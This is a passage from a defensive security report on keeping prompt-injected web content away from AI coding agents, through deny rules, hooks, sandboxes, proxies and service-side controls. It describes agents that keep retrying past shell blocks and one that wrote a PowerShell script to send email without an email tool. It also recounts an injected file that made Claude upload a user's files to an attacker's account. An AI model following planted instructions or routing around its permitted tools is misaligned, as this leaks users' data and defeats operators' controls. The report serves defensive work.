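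Suppose a model sends 30% of its fetches to unscanned tools, and an instruction to use the scanner reduces that share by the same proportion as the allowlist reduced forbidden choices. The unscanned share would fall to 5% with Haiku's reduction, but only to about 23% with Qwen's. Nobody has shown that these proportions carry over from payment tools to web fetchers, but even the smaller reduction would justify adding a one-line instruction to a project file.

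The instruction doesn't set a limit, though. If the owner of a hostile page can make the scanner fail, the remaining 5% isn't a random sample, because the model is most likely to try something else when the scanner fails. A warning has the same weakness, since it works only if the model reads and acts on it.

Removing the unguarded tools works regardless of which tool the model would have chosen. Uppala's proxy does this for the MCP tools behind it, but it can't remove WebFetch or the shell, because the client doesn't get those from an MCP server. The user has to remove them in the client, for example with a deny rule.

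## Disabling or replacing built-in tools

Removing a built-in tool from Claude Code takes one line in a settings file, but finding every other tool that can bring in the same content is harder. The example in this section follows Anthropic's documentation from November 2026 and is for a team whose agents should read the web only through a scanner, in this case *mcp-airlock-crunchtools*.

### Two kinds of deny rule

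A deny rule can name a whole tool, such as `WebFetch`, or only certain calls to a tool, such as `Bash(rm *)`, which covers shell commands that begin with `rm`. A rule that names a whole tool keeps the tool's definition out of the model's context, so the model can't call the tool and never gets a refusal to work around.

A scoped rule, written with brackets, leaves the tool available but blocks matching calls when the model attempts them. The model can detect the failure and still has the tool, so it may try another call that the rule doesn't match.

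Claude Code evaluates deny rules first, then ask rules (which prompt the user), then allow rules. The first match decides, so a narrow allow rule can't make an exception to a broad deny rule. For example, a team that denies `WebFetch` can't allow it again just for its own documentation site.

A deny rule in one settings file also overrides an allow rule in another, so a stranger's repository can't undo the deny rules in someone's own user settings. The exception is mods, add-ons that can answer permission checks and so approve a call that a deny rule blocks. By default, mods can't do this if the machine has managed settings (the ones an organisation deploys) or the user has signed in with a Team or Enterprise account.

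### A configuration for Claude Code

The team's administrator places two files on each machine. The first, `managed-mcp.json`, connects the scanner. The command here is an example of a path where the administrator might have installed it:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "airlock": {
      "type": "stdio",
      "command": "/usr/local/bin/mcp-airlock-crunchtools"
    }
  }
}
```

When this file exists, Claude Code loads only the servers that the administrator supplies and any that the application running the session registers. Users therefore can't add a second fetching server that doesn't scan what it fetches.

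Anthropic's *Control MCP server access for your organization* also describes a less restrictive option, the `managedMcpServers` setting, which provides servers and lets users keep their own. The setting can include only remote servers with an `https` address, not entries that name a program to run, so the team would first have to host the scanner on a server.

The second file, `managed-settings.json`, contains the permission rules:

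```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": [
      "WebFetch",
      "WebSearch",
      "Artifact",
      "Monitor",
      "PowerShell",
      "Bash(curl *)",
      "Bash(wget *)",
      "mcp__claude-in-chrome__*"
    ],
    "allow": [
      "mcp__airlock__safe_fetch",
      "mcp__airlock__quarantine_fetch"
    ],
    "disableBypassPermissionsMode": "disable"
  },
  "allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly": true
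}
```

The first two rules remove the built-in fetcher and search. The `Artifact` rule is easy to forget, but a bare `WebFetch` rule doesn't cover artifacts on claude.ai, and the agent may read one written by someone outside the team. Denying `Artifact` blocks those reads but also stops the agent from publishing its own pages.

`Monitor` needs its own rule because the Bash rules apply to the commands it runs but not to its WebSocket connections, which require separate approval.

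The last deny rule removes the browser tools. An organisation can also block the whole `claude-in-chrome` server with the `deniedMcpServers` setting, and its owner can turn off the Chrome extension for everyone. An individual can decline browser tools when Claude Code starts. That may not be enough in VS Code, because an earlier version of Anthropic's guide says the tools are available there whenever the user has the extension.

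The allow rules let the scanner run without an approval prompt, so that the safe way to read a page is also the easy one. They name two tools instead of the whole server, so any tool added in a later version of the scanner won't be approved automatically.

`disableBypassPermissionsMode` keeps users from turning off all permission prompts. `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` makes Claude Code ignore permission rules from users, projects and the command line. Without it, the administrator's deny rules would still hold, but users could pre-approve shell commands that bring in outside text. The setting also discards users' own deny rules, so the administrator has to copy any important ones into the managed file.

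All these rules also apply to subagents. A subagent with its own list of tools gets only the tools on that list, so one that lists WebFetch but not the scanner can no longer read web pages until the administrator adds the scanner to its list.

### Restricting the shell

Anthropic warns administrators that denying WebFetch isn't enough, because a permitted Bash tool can still reach any URL. Removing only the fetcher may also shift some fetching to the shell.

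As an invented example, suppose a team's agents read 100 hostile pages, 70 through the scanner, 25 through WebFetch and 5 through the shell. After the team denies WebFetch, the agents read 15 of those 25 pages through the scanner and 10 through the shell. The number of unscanned pages falls from 30 to 15, but all 15 now come through the shell, without WebFetch's blocklist and extraction model. Whether the team is better off depends on how much protection the extraction gave.

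The two scoped Bash rules reduce this problem. Claude Code compares them with the text of each command the model writes. It splits a compound command into parts and blocks the whole command if any part matches. But the same program can run in forms that the rule's text doesn't match, and other programs can also download pages. According to Anthropic, such a rule covers the form Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

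The rules therefore work fairly well against an agent that uses `curl` by default, but badly against one that keeps trying to get around a block, as the coding agents tested by Davidovich and colleagues did.

The team has two stronger options. It can keep the shell and confine it with Claude Code's sandbox, whose network limits don't depend on a command's text, or it can replace the two scoped rules with a bare `Bash` rule. With the bare rule, Claude Code restores its dedicated search tools on macOS and Linux, so the agent can still find, read and edit files. It can't run tests, install packages or use Git, so this option is reasonable for reviewing documents but poor for writing software.

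On Windows machines with Git Bash, which provides a Unix-style shell, any Bash deny rule in the settings also turns off the PowerShell tool by default, even if the rule covers only `curl`. Without Git Bash, PowerShell is the agent's only shell, so the configuration above leaves it with none.

Several built-in tools that can bring in outside text remain. Anthropic's *Tools reference* includes these:

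| Remaining tool | Outside text it can bring in |
|---|---|
| Bash | The output of any permitted command |
| Read | Packages, cloned repositories and saved pages |
| ReadMcpResourceTool | Material from a connected server |
| Skill | Packaged instructions, which someone else may have written |
| SendMessage | Replies from other agents and sessions |
| Agent | A subagent's report |

The team could narrow the file channel by denying `Read` for folders that contain third-party packages. But then the agent couldn't look up how a library works, which is often the best way to learn to use it correctly. The rule also wouldn't cover every shell command that can read a file.

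### Where managed settings apply

`managed-settings.json` belongs in `/Library/Application Support/ClaudeCode/` on macOS, `/etc/claude-code/` on Linux and `C:\Program Files\ClaudeCode\` on Windows. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* calls a managed deny rule "absolute", meaning users can't re-allow what it blocks.

That is true inside Claude Code, but Anthropic notes two ways around it. A developer with administrator rights on the machine can edit the file, though device-management software can restore it on a schedule. A developer can also use another program, which the managed settings don't affect.

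The file also doesn't reach every kind of Claude Code session. Organisations can deliver the same settings from Anthropic's servers, which covers some of the others:

| Session | Reads the file on the user's machine | Can get settings from the claude.ai console |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal, editor extensions, desktop Code tab | Yes | Yes |
| Cloud session hosted by Anthropic | No | Yes |
| Cowork on the user's machine | Yes, by default | No |
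| Cowork in a full virtual machine or remote | No | No |

An organisation that uses both methods can disable its own deny rules by accident. By default, Claude Code takes most settings from the highest-ranked source that contains any policy and ignores the others without a warning. Settings from Anthropic's servers rank above the file, so if someone sets only a default model in the claude.ai console, Claude Code stops applying the file's deny rules. To prevent this, an administrator can put all the rules in the console or set `managedSourcesBehavior` to `"merge"` there, so that Claude Code combines the sources.

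If the file isn't valid JSON, Claude Code won't start, so the administrator will soon find out. But if the operating system denies Claude Code permission to read the file, and no other source supplies a policy, every session starts without the rules.

A misspelled tool name in a deny rule normally produces a warning at startup. Names that contain an underscore are exempt from this check, so a typo in the `mcp__claude-in-chrome__*` rule would leave the browser available without any warning.

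### Codex, ChatGPT and other clients

Codex needs fewer changes because its shell is offline by default. A team can turn off web search and connect the scanner, and the agent can still run tests. In Claude Code, the same combination requires the sandbox. In both clients, the agent can still read saved files without a scan.

Administrators use `requirements.toml` to make Codex settings binding. The *Complete Settings File Builder for Admins*, a web form from the security vendor PromptArmor, generates this file and Claude Code's `managed-settings.json`.

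OpenAI has separate controls for browsers and desktop applications. According to OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace*, a user's approval can't override an administrator's restriction. Administrators can turn off Computer Use, which lets an agent operate other applications, or limit it to selected applications. If two rules conflict, the blocking rule takes precedence. The guide also mentions "site tools", which are available only if the current web page provides them. These look like the tools websites offer through WebMCP, so an administrator who allows browser use should find out whether site tools come with it.

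The Next Web reports that OpenAI added a lockdown mode to ChatGPT in June 2026, aimed at the class of attack that Rehberger demonstrated on Claude Code. A vendor's mode has an advantage over a hand-written deny list because the vendor knows every tool it ships and can update the mode when it adds one. However, the user has to trust the vendor's choice of what to restrict, and should test the mode like any other configuration.

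Rules written for Claude Code have no effect on Cursor, VS Code with GitHub Copilot or Gemini CLI, which need their own settings. If a developer has Claude Code's extension and Copilot open in the same VS Code window, the managed deny rules apply only to Claude Code. Before relying on a setting in any of these other clients, the administrator should check whether it removes the tool from the model's list or only adds an approval prompt, and whether a user or a project file can reverse it. As in Claude Code, a model with a shell can still reach the web after the web tools are removed, unless something also limits the shell's network access.

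### Testing for remaining channels

The first check is whether the rules have loaded. In Claude Code, `/status` should show "Enterprise managed settings (file)" and lists any managed sources the client skipped. `claude doctor` lists invalid entries the client dropped. `claude mcp list` should show only the scanner.

The next step is to check which tools the model receives. Anthropic suggests asking Claude which tools it has and running `/mcp` for the exact names of the connected ones. Claude's answer is a conversational summary, so it may leave something out. A tester with a decrypting proxy, like the one McCanna used, can instead read the list in the client's requests. Deny rules can't remove every tool, because Claude Code's advisor tool runs on Anthropic's side and has no name a rule could use.

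A marker page then shows which channels still bring in web content:

1. Put a page on a test website with a harmless sentence that contains a random string. Give each channel its own address, so that the website's log shows which channel made the request and a cached copy can't confuse the result.
2. Ask the agent to read the page through one channel at a time, including the scanner, the shell, the browser, a subagent and any other connected server. Leave the random string out of the request, so the agent can only get it from the page.
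3. After each attempt, check whether the string appeared in the conversation and whether the scanner logged the page.
4. Save a copy of the page in the project folder and ask the agent to read the file.

The page needs an ordinary public address. Because WebFetch refuses local ones, a local test page could make an enabled fetcher look disabled.

| String in the conversation | Entry in the scanner's log | Likely meaning |
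|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The scanner received the page and passed it |
| Yes | No | The channel is open and unchecked |
| No | Yes | The scanner blocked the page or failed |
| No | No | The channel is closed, or the agent didn't try it |

The tester has to check the transcript for a refusal from the client to tell the two meanings in the last row apart. The shell test works best if the tester asks for the page's text, lets the agent choose the command and repeats the test several times, because a scoped rule may block the agent's first command but not its second.

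The configuration above will probably fail at two points. Unless the team also turns on the sandbox, a persistent agent can still fetch the page through the shell, and the saved copy will reach the model without an entry in the scanner's log. The administrator can close these channels or accept the risk, but should record the decision.

The marker page only shows whether the scanner runs. Testing detection requires another page with harmless text that the scanner should flag.

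The whole test needs repeating after client updates, because an update can reopen a channel without any change to the settings. For example, a bare `WebFetch` deny rule blocked every read of an artifact before version 2.1.268 of Claude Code, but has blocked none since. Similarly, some administrators had used an allowlist to keep connected servers in `managed-mcp.json` from loading, but starting with version 2.1.259, most of those servers loaded with no prompt or notice.

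Managed settings can also specify which versions of Claude Code the organisation accepts, so the administrator has time to test new ones. But this also delays security fixes.

### What strict settings cost

The most obvious drawback is that the agent can do less. Without WebSearch, it can read only pages whose addresses it already has or finds along the way. A connected search tool can replace WebSearch, but its results are also outside content. Without the browser tools, the agent also loses access to sites where the user is signed in.

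Replacing WebFetch also removes its extraction step. `safe_fetch` returns the whole cleaned page, so more untrusted text enters the main model's context, which fills up faster. `quarantine_fetch` returns an extract, but it sends the page to Google's Gemini, which an organisation may not want for confidential pages.

The scanner also becomes a single point of failure. If it crashes, every agent on the team loses web access, and if it wrongly blocks a page, the agent has no other approved way to read it. A flaw in the scanner would affect every page the agents fetch.

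The scanner can also be missing from a session even when it works reliably. If the team provides it through `managedMcpServers` in settings from Anthropic's servers, Claude Code doesn't apply a cached copy of that setting until the server confirms it. If the confirmation fails, the session continues without the scanner. Users can also turn the scanner off for themselves under either of the administrator's two methods.

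With WebFetch denied, the agent then has no fetcher, which is inconvenient but fairly safe if something also limits the shell. Having no fetcher is better than falling back to an unscanned one, so a team that installs a scanner should deny WebFetch at the same time.

Users may also be tempted to disable strict settings. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, write that users are "sure to disable quickly" any blanket restriction, such as a sandbox without network access, because it gets in the way of their work. They offer no user study to support this, and the claim helps them argue for their own, more flexible design. It is still plausible, especially for developers who control their own machines.

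They object to fixed rules mainly because the same action can be harmless in one task and harmful in another. In their example, an agent copies a configuration file that contains a private key into a new project and later publishes the project on GitHub. Copying a file and publishing a project are both normal, so banning either one to prevent the leak would also block a lot of ordinary work.

Adam and colleagues propose analysing each tool's code in advance and then applying limits specific to each call. This depends on developers adding small sandboxes to their tools, and the only results so far are preliminary and come from one real MCP server, so a team can't use it in place of deny rules yet.

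Help Net Security's *Prismor* gives some figures for the trade-off. Prismor is an open-source program that checks an agent's tool calls against a policy, and its developers score their own preset policies for coverage and friction:

| Preset | Purpose | Coverage | Friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| dev-safe | Feature work on unfamiliar code | 31% | 9% |
| regulated-airgap | No network or shell access | 100% | 90% |

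The first 31 points of coverage add 9 points of friction, and the remaining 69 add another 81. If the scores mean roughly what their names suggest, the first restrictions interfere little with work, while complete coverage interferes a great deal. But these are the developers' own ratings, and the article doesn't explain how they calculated them. The scores don't establish that nine out of ten tasks would fail at 90% friction, or that no hostile text could reach the model at 100% coverage.

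Managed settings stop users from re-enabling a tool in Claude Code, but users can still open another client. In the earlier worked example, closing the gap cut the undetected share of hostile pages from 14.5% to 5%. Suppose the strict policy annoys some team members enough that they move their work to a client with no scanner. If a tenth of the hostile pages arrive through that client, the undetected share returns to 14.5%. If more do, the team misses a larger share of hostile pages than it did before closing the gap.

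Introducing restrictions gradually makes this less likely. Prismor's rules only log calls at first, and users then choose which rules should block calls. A Claude Code team can also review its tool call records before it writes the deny list. If the records show that half the team relies on the browser to test web pages, the administrator can give that group a different policy, for instance by deploying a different file to its machines.

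## Placing the check where every channel must pass

A deny list has to name every tool that brings in outside text, and a single client update can leave it incomplete. A defender can instead put the check at a point that the text has to pass whichever tool the model picks. The four candidates are the client's tool loop, a boundary around the processes the agent starts, the network, and the service that receives the agent's requests. A check in the tool loop or on the network can read text on its way to the model, while a process boundary or a rule at the receiving service can only limit what a hijacked agent does.

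### In the client's tool loop

Most of what Claude Code's tools return passes through the client before the model receives it, whether it comes from WebFetch, the shell or a connected server. An operator can add a check here with a hook, which is code that the client runs at a set moment. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* gives this order of events for a successful call:

1. The model emits a tool call.
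2. Claude Code runs any `PreToolUse` hook and passes it the tool's name and arguments. The hook can allow the call, deny it, refer it to the user or change the arguments.
3. The tool runs.
4. Claude Code runs any `PostToolUse` hook and passes it the result.
5. The result goes to the model.

In step 4, the hook can return an `updatedToolOutput` field, which replaces the tool's result before the model receives it. This works for both built-in and connected tools, so a scanner in a hook can remove a planted instruction from WebFetch or `curl` output.

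If a `PostToolUse` hook returns `decision: "block"`, which is the more obvious option, the model still receives the original result, with the hook's reason next to it. A scanner that "blocks" a page this way only adds a warning. Anthropic advises wording such notes as plain facts, because text that looks like a system command can trigger Claude's defences against prompt injection.

A basic setup needs two hooks. The two programs here are invented examples that the operator would have to supply:

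```json
{
  "hooks": {
    "PostToolUse": [
      {
        "matcher": "*",
        "hooks": [
          { "type": "command", "command": "/usr/local/bin/clean-result" }
        ]
      }
    ],
    "PostToolBatch": [
      {
        "hooks": [
          {
            "type": "command",
            "command": "/usr/local/bin/check-batch",
            "onFailure": "block"
          }
        ]
      }
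    ]
  }
}
```

The first hook cleans the result of each successful call. The asterisk matches every tool name, so the hook also covers tools added in later updates without a change to the settings. Hooks from settings files also run inside subagents. When a tool reads a saved file, the hook cleans the result, no matter how long ago the agent downloaded the file.

The second hook is there because the first can fail in three ways:

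- **Wrong format.** Built-in tools return structured objects. Bash, for instance, has separate fields for normal output and error messages. If the hook sends back a plain sentence, Claude Code ignores it and gives the model the original text. The hook should copy the object it received and change only the text inside.
- **Failed calls.** `PostToolUse` hooks run only after a call succeeds. After a failure, a different hook can add a comment but can't change the error, which usually includes whatever the command printed. A failing test that prints a stranger's text therefore delivers it uncleaned.
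- **Crashes and timeouts.** By default, Claude Code carries on when a hook breaks. Since version 2.1.295, `onFailure: "block"` can make a broken hook block the action, but after a tool has run this amounts to the same warning as before. A crashed scanner can't hold back a result.

`PostToolBatch` runs once all the calls in a batch have finished, and it receives the content the model is about to get. It can stop the loop before the next request to the model, and with `onFailure` set to `"block"`, a crash stops the loop too. The drawback is that one bad page interrupts the whole task. The page presumably also stays in the conversation, so the user would do better to start a new session than to continue.

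Some text never arrives as a tool result. When a user mentions a file with `@` in a prompt, Claude Code inserts the contents without a tool call, so no tool hook runs. An administrator can turn this off with `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_FILE_MENTIONS`, and the model then has to open the file with a tool. Claude Code runs a hook when it loads a CLAUDE.md file, but that hook can't stop the file from loading. Monitor relays messages after its call has returned, so a hook on the result presumably misses them too. WebFetch's extraction model normally reads the page before any hook receives the answer.

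Users can't switch off hooks that an administrator puts in managed settings, but they can add their own. If two hooks rewrite the same result, one rewrite can replace the other, so a user's or project's hook could undo the scanner's work. The `allowManagedHooksOnly` setting prevents this.

Anthropic's proxies for Claude Code and Cowork can check results in the same place. In its May 2026 account of containment, Anthropic says a small, fast model can do this, but it doesn't specify which results the proxies inspect or how much they catch.

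Auto mode's classifier also works in the tool loop, but it reviews the agent's actions and never receives tool results. Anthropic reports that the classifier catches roughly 83% of overeager actions, which go beyond what the user asked for, and blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. It may stop a hijacked agent's next command, but it can't keep the planted text out of the context.

### Around the agent's processes

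Claude Code originally relied on the user to supervise it. It could read files freely but asked for approval before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these prompts. It says people paid less attention to each prompt the more of them they got, though the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests were probably harmless. Users also had to approve a download before anyone knew what it contained.

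Anthropic then added a sandbox, which cut the number of prompts by 84%, so users could give each remaining prompt more thought. That figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped.

Unlike the scoped deny rules on `curl` and `wget`, the sandbox doesn't depend on how the model phrases a command. The operating system enforces it on the running process and everything that process starts. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* gives these defaults:

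- Commands can write only in the working folder.
- They can read almost the whole disk, including files that hold credentials.
- They can reach the network only through a proxy outside the sandbox. No site is allowed in advance, and the user gets a prompt the first time a command needs a new one.

For the team in the previous section, this closes the route that the deny rules left open. If the managed settings allow no sites and `allowManagedDomainsOnly` is on, no program run from the shell can fetch the marker page. The team will probably want to allow a package registry so that the agent can install software. Commands can then also download text from any package on the registry, because the sandbox restricts where they connect but doesn't inspect what they download.

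The sandbox covers only Bash commands and their child processes. Permission rules govern the file tools, WebFetch and connected tools, and when Claude controls the screen, it works on the user's real desktop. The University of Vermont tells its staff that the most common mistake is to assume the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads. If an administrator blocks a folder of downloaded documents with a `denyRead` entry in the sandbox settings, `cat` can't read it but the Read tool still can. A `Read` deny rule blocks both, because Claude Code merges the paths in such rules into the sandbox's configuration.

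The defaults also leave some ways around the boundary. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it, unless `failIfUnavailable` is on. If a command fails because of the sandbox, the model may retry it outside, subject to the usual permission check, unless `allowUnsandboxedCommands` is off. An administrator can set both, but no managed setting stops developers from adding programs to `excludedCommands`, the list of commands that run unsandboxed.

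On macOS, GitHub's command-line program may fail inside the sandbox, and Anthropic suggests excluding it from the sandbox. That program prints bug reports and comments written by strangers, so excluding it for a technical reason can reopen one of the shell's main channels for outside text. The sandbox isn't supported on native Windows.

GitHub documents a similar limit for its Copilot agent's firewall, which applies only to processes that the agent starts through its Bash tool. It doesn't cover MCP servers or the setup steps that prepare the agent's environment, so a fetcher connected through MCP can reach a site that the firewall would block for `curl`. The firewall also works only in GitHub's Actions environment, so it doesn't protect an agent on a developer's laptop. When it blocks a request, it posts the address and the command on the pull request, which gives reviewers a record.

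A sandbox can cover more than this. According to *GitHub Copilot Sandboxing*, the local sandbox in Copilot's command-line client, which is in public preview, also encloses the built-in search tools and local MCP servers. Anthropic offers its sandbox as a separate program that can wrap all of Claude Code, which would put WebFetch inside the boundary too.

Enclosing everything has drawbacks, as Anthropic found with Cowork. The first version ran the entire agent in a virtual machine. If the machine failed to start, the user couldn't ask Claude what was wrong, so Anthropic moved the agent loop outside and kept only code execution inside. It also moved local MCP servers out because they were harder to audit inside, broke when the virtual machine changed, and sometimes needed programs on the user's computer. Anthropic thinks moving the loop reduced security only minimally, since the agent still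 executes code inside the virtual machine. But the virtual machine no longer encloses every tool, so a defender can't check everything the agent reads at its boundary.

The virtual machine also hid the agent from the customers' own security software, which could detect that the machine was running but couldn't inspect it. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards but can't monitor the agent live. A company that relies on a scanner on the host computer may therefore lose coverage by isolating the agent this way.

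### On the network

A process boundary can force all traffic through a single exit, where a proxy can read it. Help Net Security's *Pipelock* describes an open-source proxy by Joshua Waldrep that works this way. The agent holds the secrets it needs, such as API keys, but can reach the network only through the proxy, which holds no secrets of its own. A hijacked agent can send a key out only through the proxy's scanner, and an attacker who breaks into the proxy finds no stored keys.

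Waldrep says many other tools need the agent's cooperation: "Those controls only work while the agent keeps calling them." His criticism also applies to connected scanners. Pipelock doesn't depend on which tool the model picks, but it does depend on isolation that the operator has to set up with firewall rules, a restricted container network or something similar. Without that isolation, a program that ignores the proxy settings can connect directly, so Pipelock covers only part of the traffic.

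Pipelock scans outgoing traffic for 48 kinds of credential. It also scans incoming responses for 25 patterns typical of injected instructions, after undoing tricks such as invisible characters and lookalike letters. It covers web traffic, MCP messages and WebSockets, so it could inspect the messages that Monitor receives. It blocks anything it can't process, including oversized pages and compressed files it can't open, whereas a broken `PostToolUse` hook lets the result through.

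Help Net Security gives no detection rates. Twenty-five fixed patterns will probably catch copied attack phrases and miss instructions that read like ordinary documentation.

The proxy built into Claude Code's sandbox doesn't decrypt traffic, so it can allow or block requests only by hostname, which the requesting program supplies. Anthropic warns that a program may be able to name an allowed site and reach a different one. To prevent this, an operator can supply a proxy that decrypts the traffic and install its certificate inside the sandbox. That proxy handles every password and private page in readable form, so it needs careful protection.

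Decryption doesn't help when the model provider fetches the page, as with Codex's web search or the web fetch tool in Anthropic's API, because the model has read the page before any response reaches the user's network. The operator has to turn these tools off in the client or the API request, since blocking the provider's address would also cut off the model.

#### What an allowed domain grants

Allowing a tool to contact a domain lets it use everything the domain offers. Anthropic learned this from an outside report about Cowork, whose proxy had to allow `api.anthropic.com` because the product can't work without it. A file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's key to the same service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the upload through because the destination was on its list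 of allowed domains.

Anthropic now describes an entry on such a list as a "capability grant". It fixed the problem by adding another proxy inside the virtual machine, which decrypts traffic to the API and passes only requests with that machine's own session token. The proxy has to be there because Anthropic's servers can't tell a Cowork request from any other customer's.

The same reasoning applies to incoming text. Allowing `github.com` so that an agent can read its own team's code also lets it read public repositories and comments by any stranger. Anthropic's new proxy also removes request headers that would make the API fetch pages for the agent, because an allowed service that can fetch pages gives the agent a way to reach the rest of the web. A domain allowlist therefore controls content well only where the operator trusts every author on each site, as on an internal documentation server.

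Anthropic had written the failed proxy itself, while the standard isolation software around it did not fail. A team that builds its own filtering proxy should expect it to need more review than any other part.

### At the receiving service

A company can also put the check at the service that carries out an action. Ben Greenberg argues for this in *Your Agent Has a Side Door* (November 2026). He retells a story from Michael Forrester of Accenture about an employee who wanted an agent to send email. The company hadn't given the agent an email tool, so the agent wrote a PowerShell script and sent the message through Outlook with the employee's own access.

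The agent had no email tool but found another way to send email, with no injection or malice involved. Forrester didn't consider this a security violation, since the agent used only what was already on an approved machine. The story is a single second-hand anecdote, so it can't show how common such workarounds are, but it fits the persistence that Davidovich and colleagues measured in coding agents.

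Greenberg recommends starting from the action and listing every route to it. For email, he lists an MCP tool, a script that drives the local mail program, a browser signed in to webmail, and any API token with permission to send. The next step is to note whose identity the mail service receives on each route. The MCP tool may use its own restricted account, while the script and the browser act as the employee. A gateway controls only the MCP tool, but a rule at the mail service applies to every route.

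The mail service can't apply a rule to the agent alone if the agent's requests look exactly like the employee's, so a ban on sending would stop the employee too. Enforcing the rule there works much better if the agent has its own account and can't use the employee's credentials. Cowork does something like this for its virtual machine. The user's credentials stay in the host's keychain, and the machine gets a limited token for each session that can be revoked separately.

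Like WriteGuard, such a rule restricts actions but leaves any planted instruction in the context, where it may affect the rest of the work. The service can reduce exposure by limiting which mailboxes or documents the agent's account may read. It can't protect against a hostile web page, because the service receiving that request belongs to the attacker or to a site the company doesn't control.

### Designs that combine several places

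Help Net Security's *IronCurtain* describes an early research project by the security engineer Niels Provos in which an agent writes code that runs in an isolated environment. Each action in that code becomes an MCP tool call. A separate trusted process checks the call against a policy, then allows it, denies it or refers it to the user. Results return through the same process, and the agent never gets the user's credentials or direct access to their files.

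Unlike a deny list, IronCurtain rejects unknown tools. The user writes the policy in plain English, a language model translates it into rules, and other models test and correct the translation. A mistake in translation could still allow something the user meant to forbid.

The trusted process is in the right place to check content, because results have to pass through it. But Help Net Security describes only rules about calls and their arguments, with no scan of the results. An operator who wanted to filter web pages would have to add a scanner to the trusted process.

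*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, October 2026) describes the most detailed combination. Its design is for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. It assumes that an attacker already controls the agent completely, and it requires every action to go through a checked channel. The agent can contact only the hostname lookup service, a gateway and the model provider, so it has no direct route to the Kubernetes control interface. The tool servers behind the gateway hold the credentials.

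One of the paper's examples is a log line, written by an attacker, with an instruction to scale an online shop's checkout service down to zero copies. The design has three defences:

1. A separate "reader" agent with read-only tools and no outside network access reads the log. It passes a structured summary, marked as quoted data, to the "planner" agent that decides what to do.
2. If the planner still requests the change, the gateway denies it, because its rules examine a call's arguments as well as the tool's name.
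3. If someone has misconfigured the gateway, Kubernetes itself refuses the change. This rule holds even if the agent gets around the gateway with a stolen credential.

The three checks that an attack has to defeat are less independent than Podala Narasimha says. The gateway and Kubernetes both forbid the same known action, so a harmful action that nobody listed passes both. The reader's summary can also repeat the attacker's claim in different words, as WebFetch's extraction model can. Podala Narasimha acknowledges that misleading summaries and harmful but permitted actions remain possible, and reports no measurements of attack success or cost.

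The gateway also cleans tool responses. It can strip markup that often hides instructions, limit the size of responses and label where they came from. The paper treats these steps as hygiene that reduces injection without eliminating it. Another gap in the design follows from Anthropic's experience with allowed domains. The agent has to reach the model provider directly, and if the provider offers web search at that address, pages can enter the context without passing through the gateway. The operator needs to disable web search or route model traffic through the gateway too, a step the paper makes optional.

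Help Net Security's *Wirken* describes an open-source gateway between AI agents and messaging apps such as Signal and Slack. The gateway keeps credentials in an encrypted vault, runs shell commands in a temporary container without network access, and doesn't run them if the container isn't available. It also writes each action to a signed log before the action happens.

Wirken's disclosed gaps reverse the problem this report began with, because its built-in shell is offline but MCP servers make their own outbound connections. A connected fetcher can therefore bring in pages that Wirken's network controls don't cover. The component that contacts the model provider also makes its own connections. Wirken's injection detector only flags suspicious text and lets it through. Because Help Net Security reports these gaps, an operator can close them, for example by running the whole system behind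 a proxy like Pipelock.

### Which place covers which channel

The tool loop is the best place to start for a user who wants every page checked, because a hook there can replace text from both built-in and connected tools. Controls in the sandbox and the network help most with the shell, where a persistent agent has the most alternatives. A rule at the receiving service is the last defence when planted text gets through. The table assumes Claude Code with hooks on every tool, its own sandbox, and a decrypting proxy that local programs can't avoid.

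| Channel | Tool loop | Process boundary | Network | Receiving service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebFetch | Can replace the answer, usually after the extraction model has read the page | Not covered | Can scan the page | No control over a stranger's site |
| WebSearch | Can replace the results | Not covered | Only within traffic to Anthropic | Depends on Anthropic |
| Web fetch in Anthropic's API | Too late: the model has read the page | Not covered | Too late, for the same reason | Depends on Anthropic |
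| Browser | Can replace results; screenshots need an image scanner | Not covered | Can scan the page before its scripts run | Can limit what the signed-in account may read or do |
| Shell, successful command | Can replace the output | Limits sites and files | Can scan downloads | Can limit the account that the command uses |
| Shell, failed command | Can only add a note or stop the loop | Limits sites and files | Can scan downloads | Can limit the account that the command uses |
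| Saved file opened with Read | Can replace the contents | Not covered | Only when the file first arrives | No control |
| File mentioned with `@`, or CLAUDE.md | Can't replace the contents | Not covered | Only when the file first arrives | No control |
| Connected tool | Can replace the result | Not covered | Can scan traffic from a local server | Can limit the server's account |
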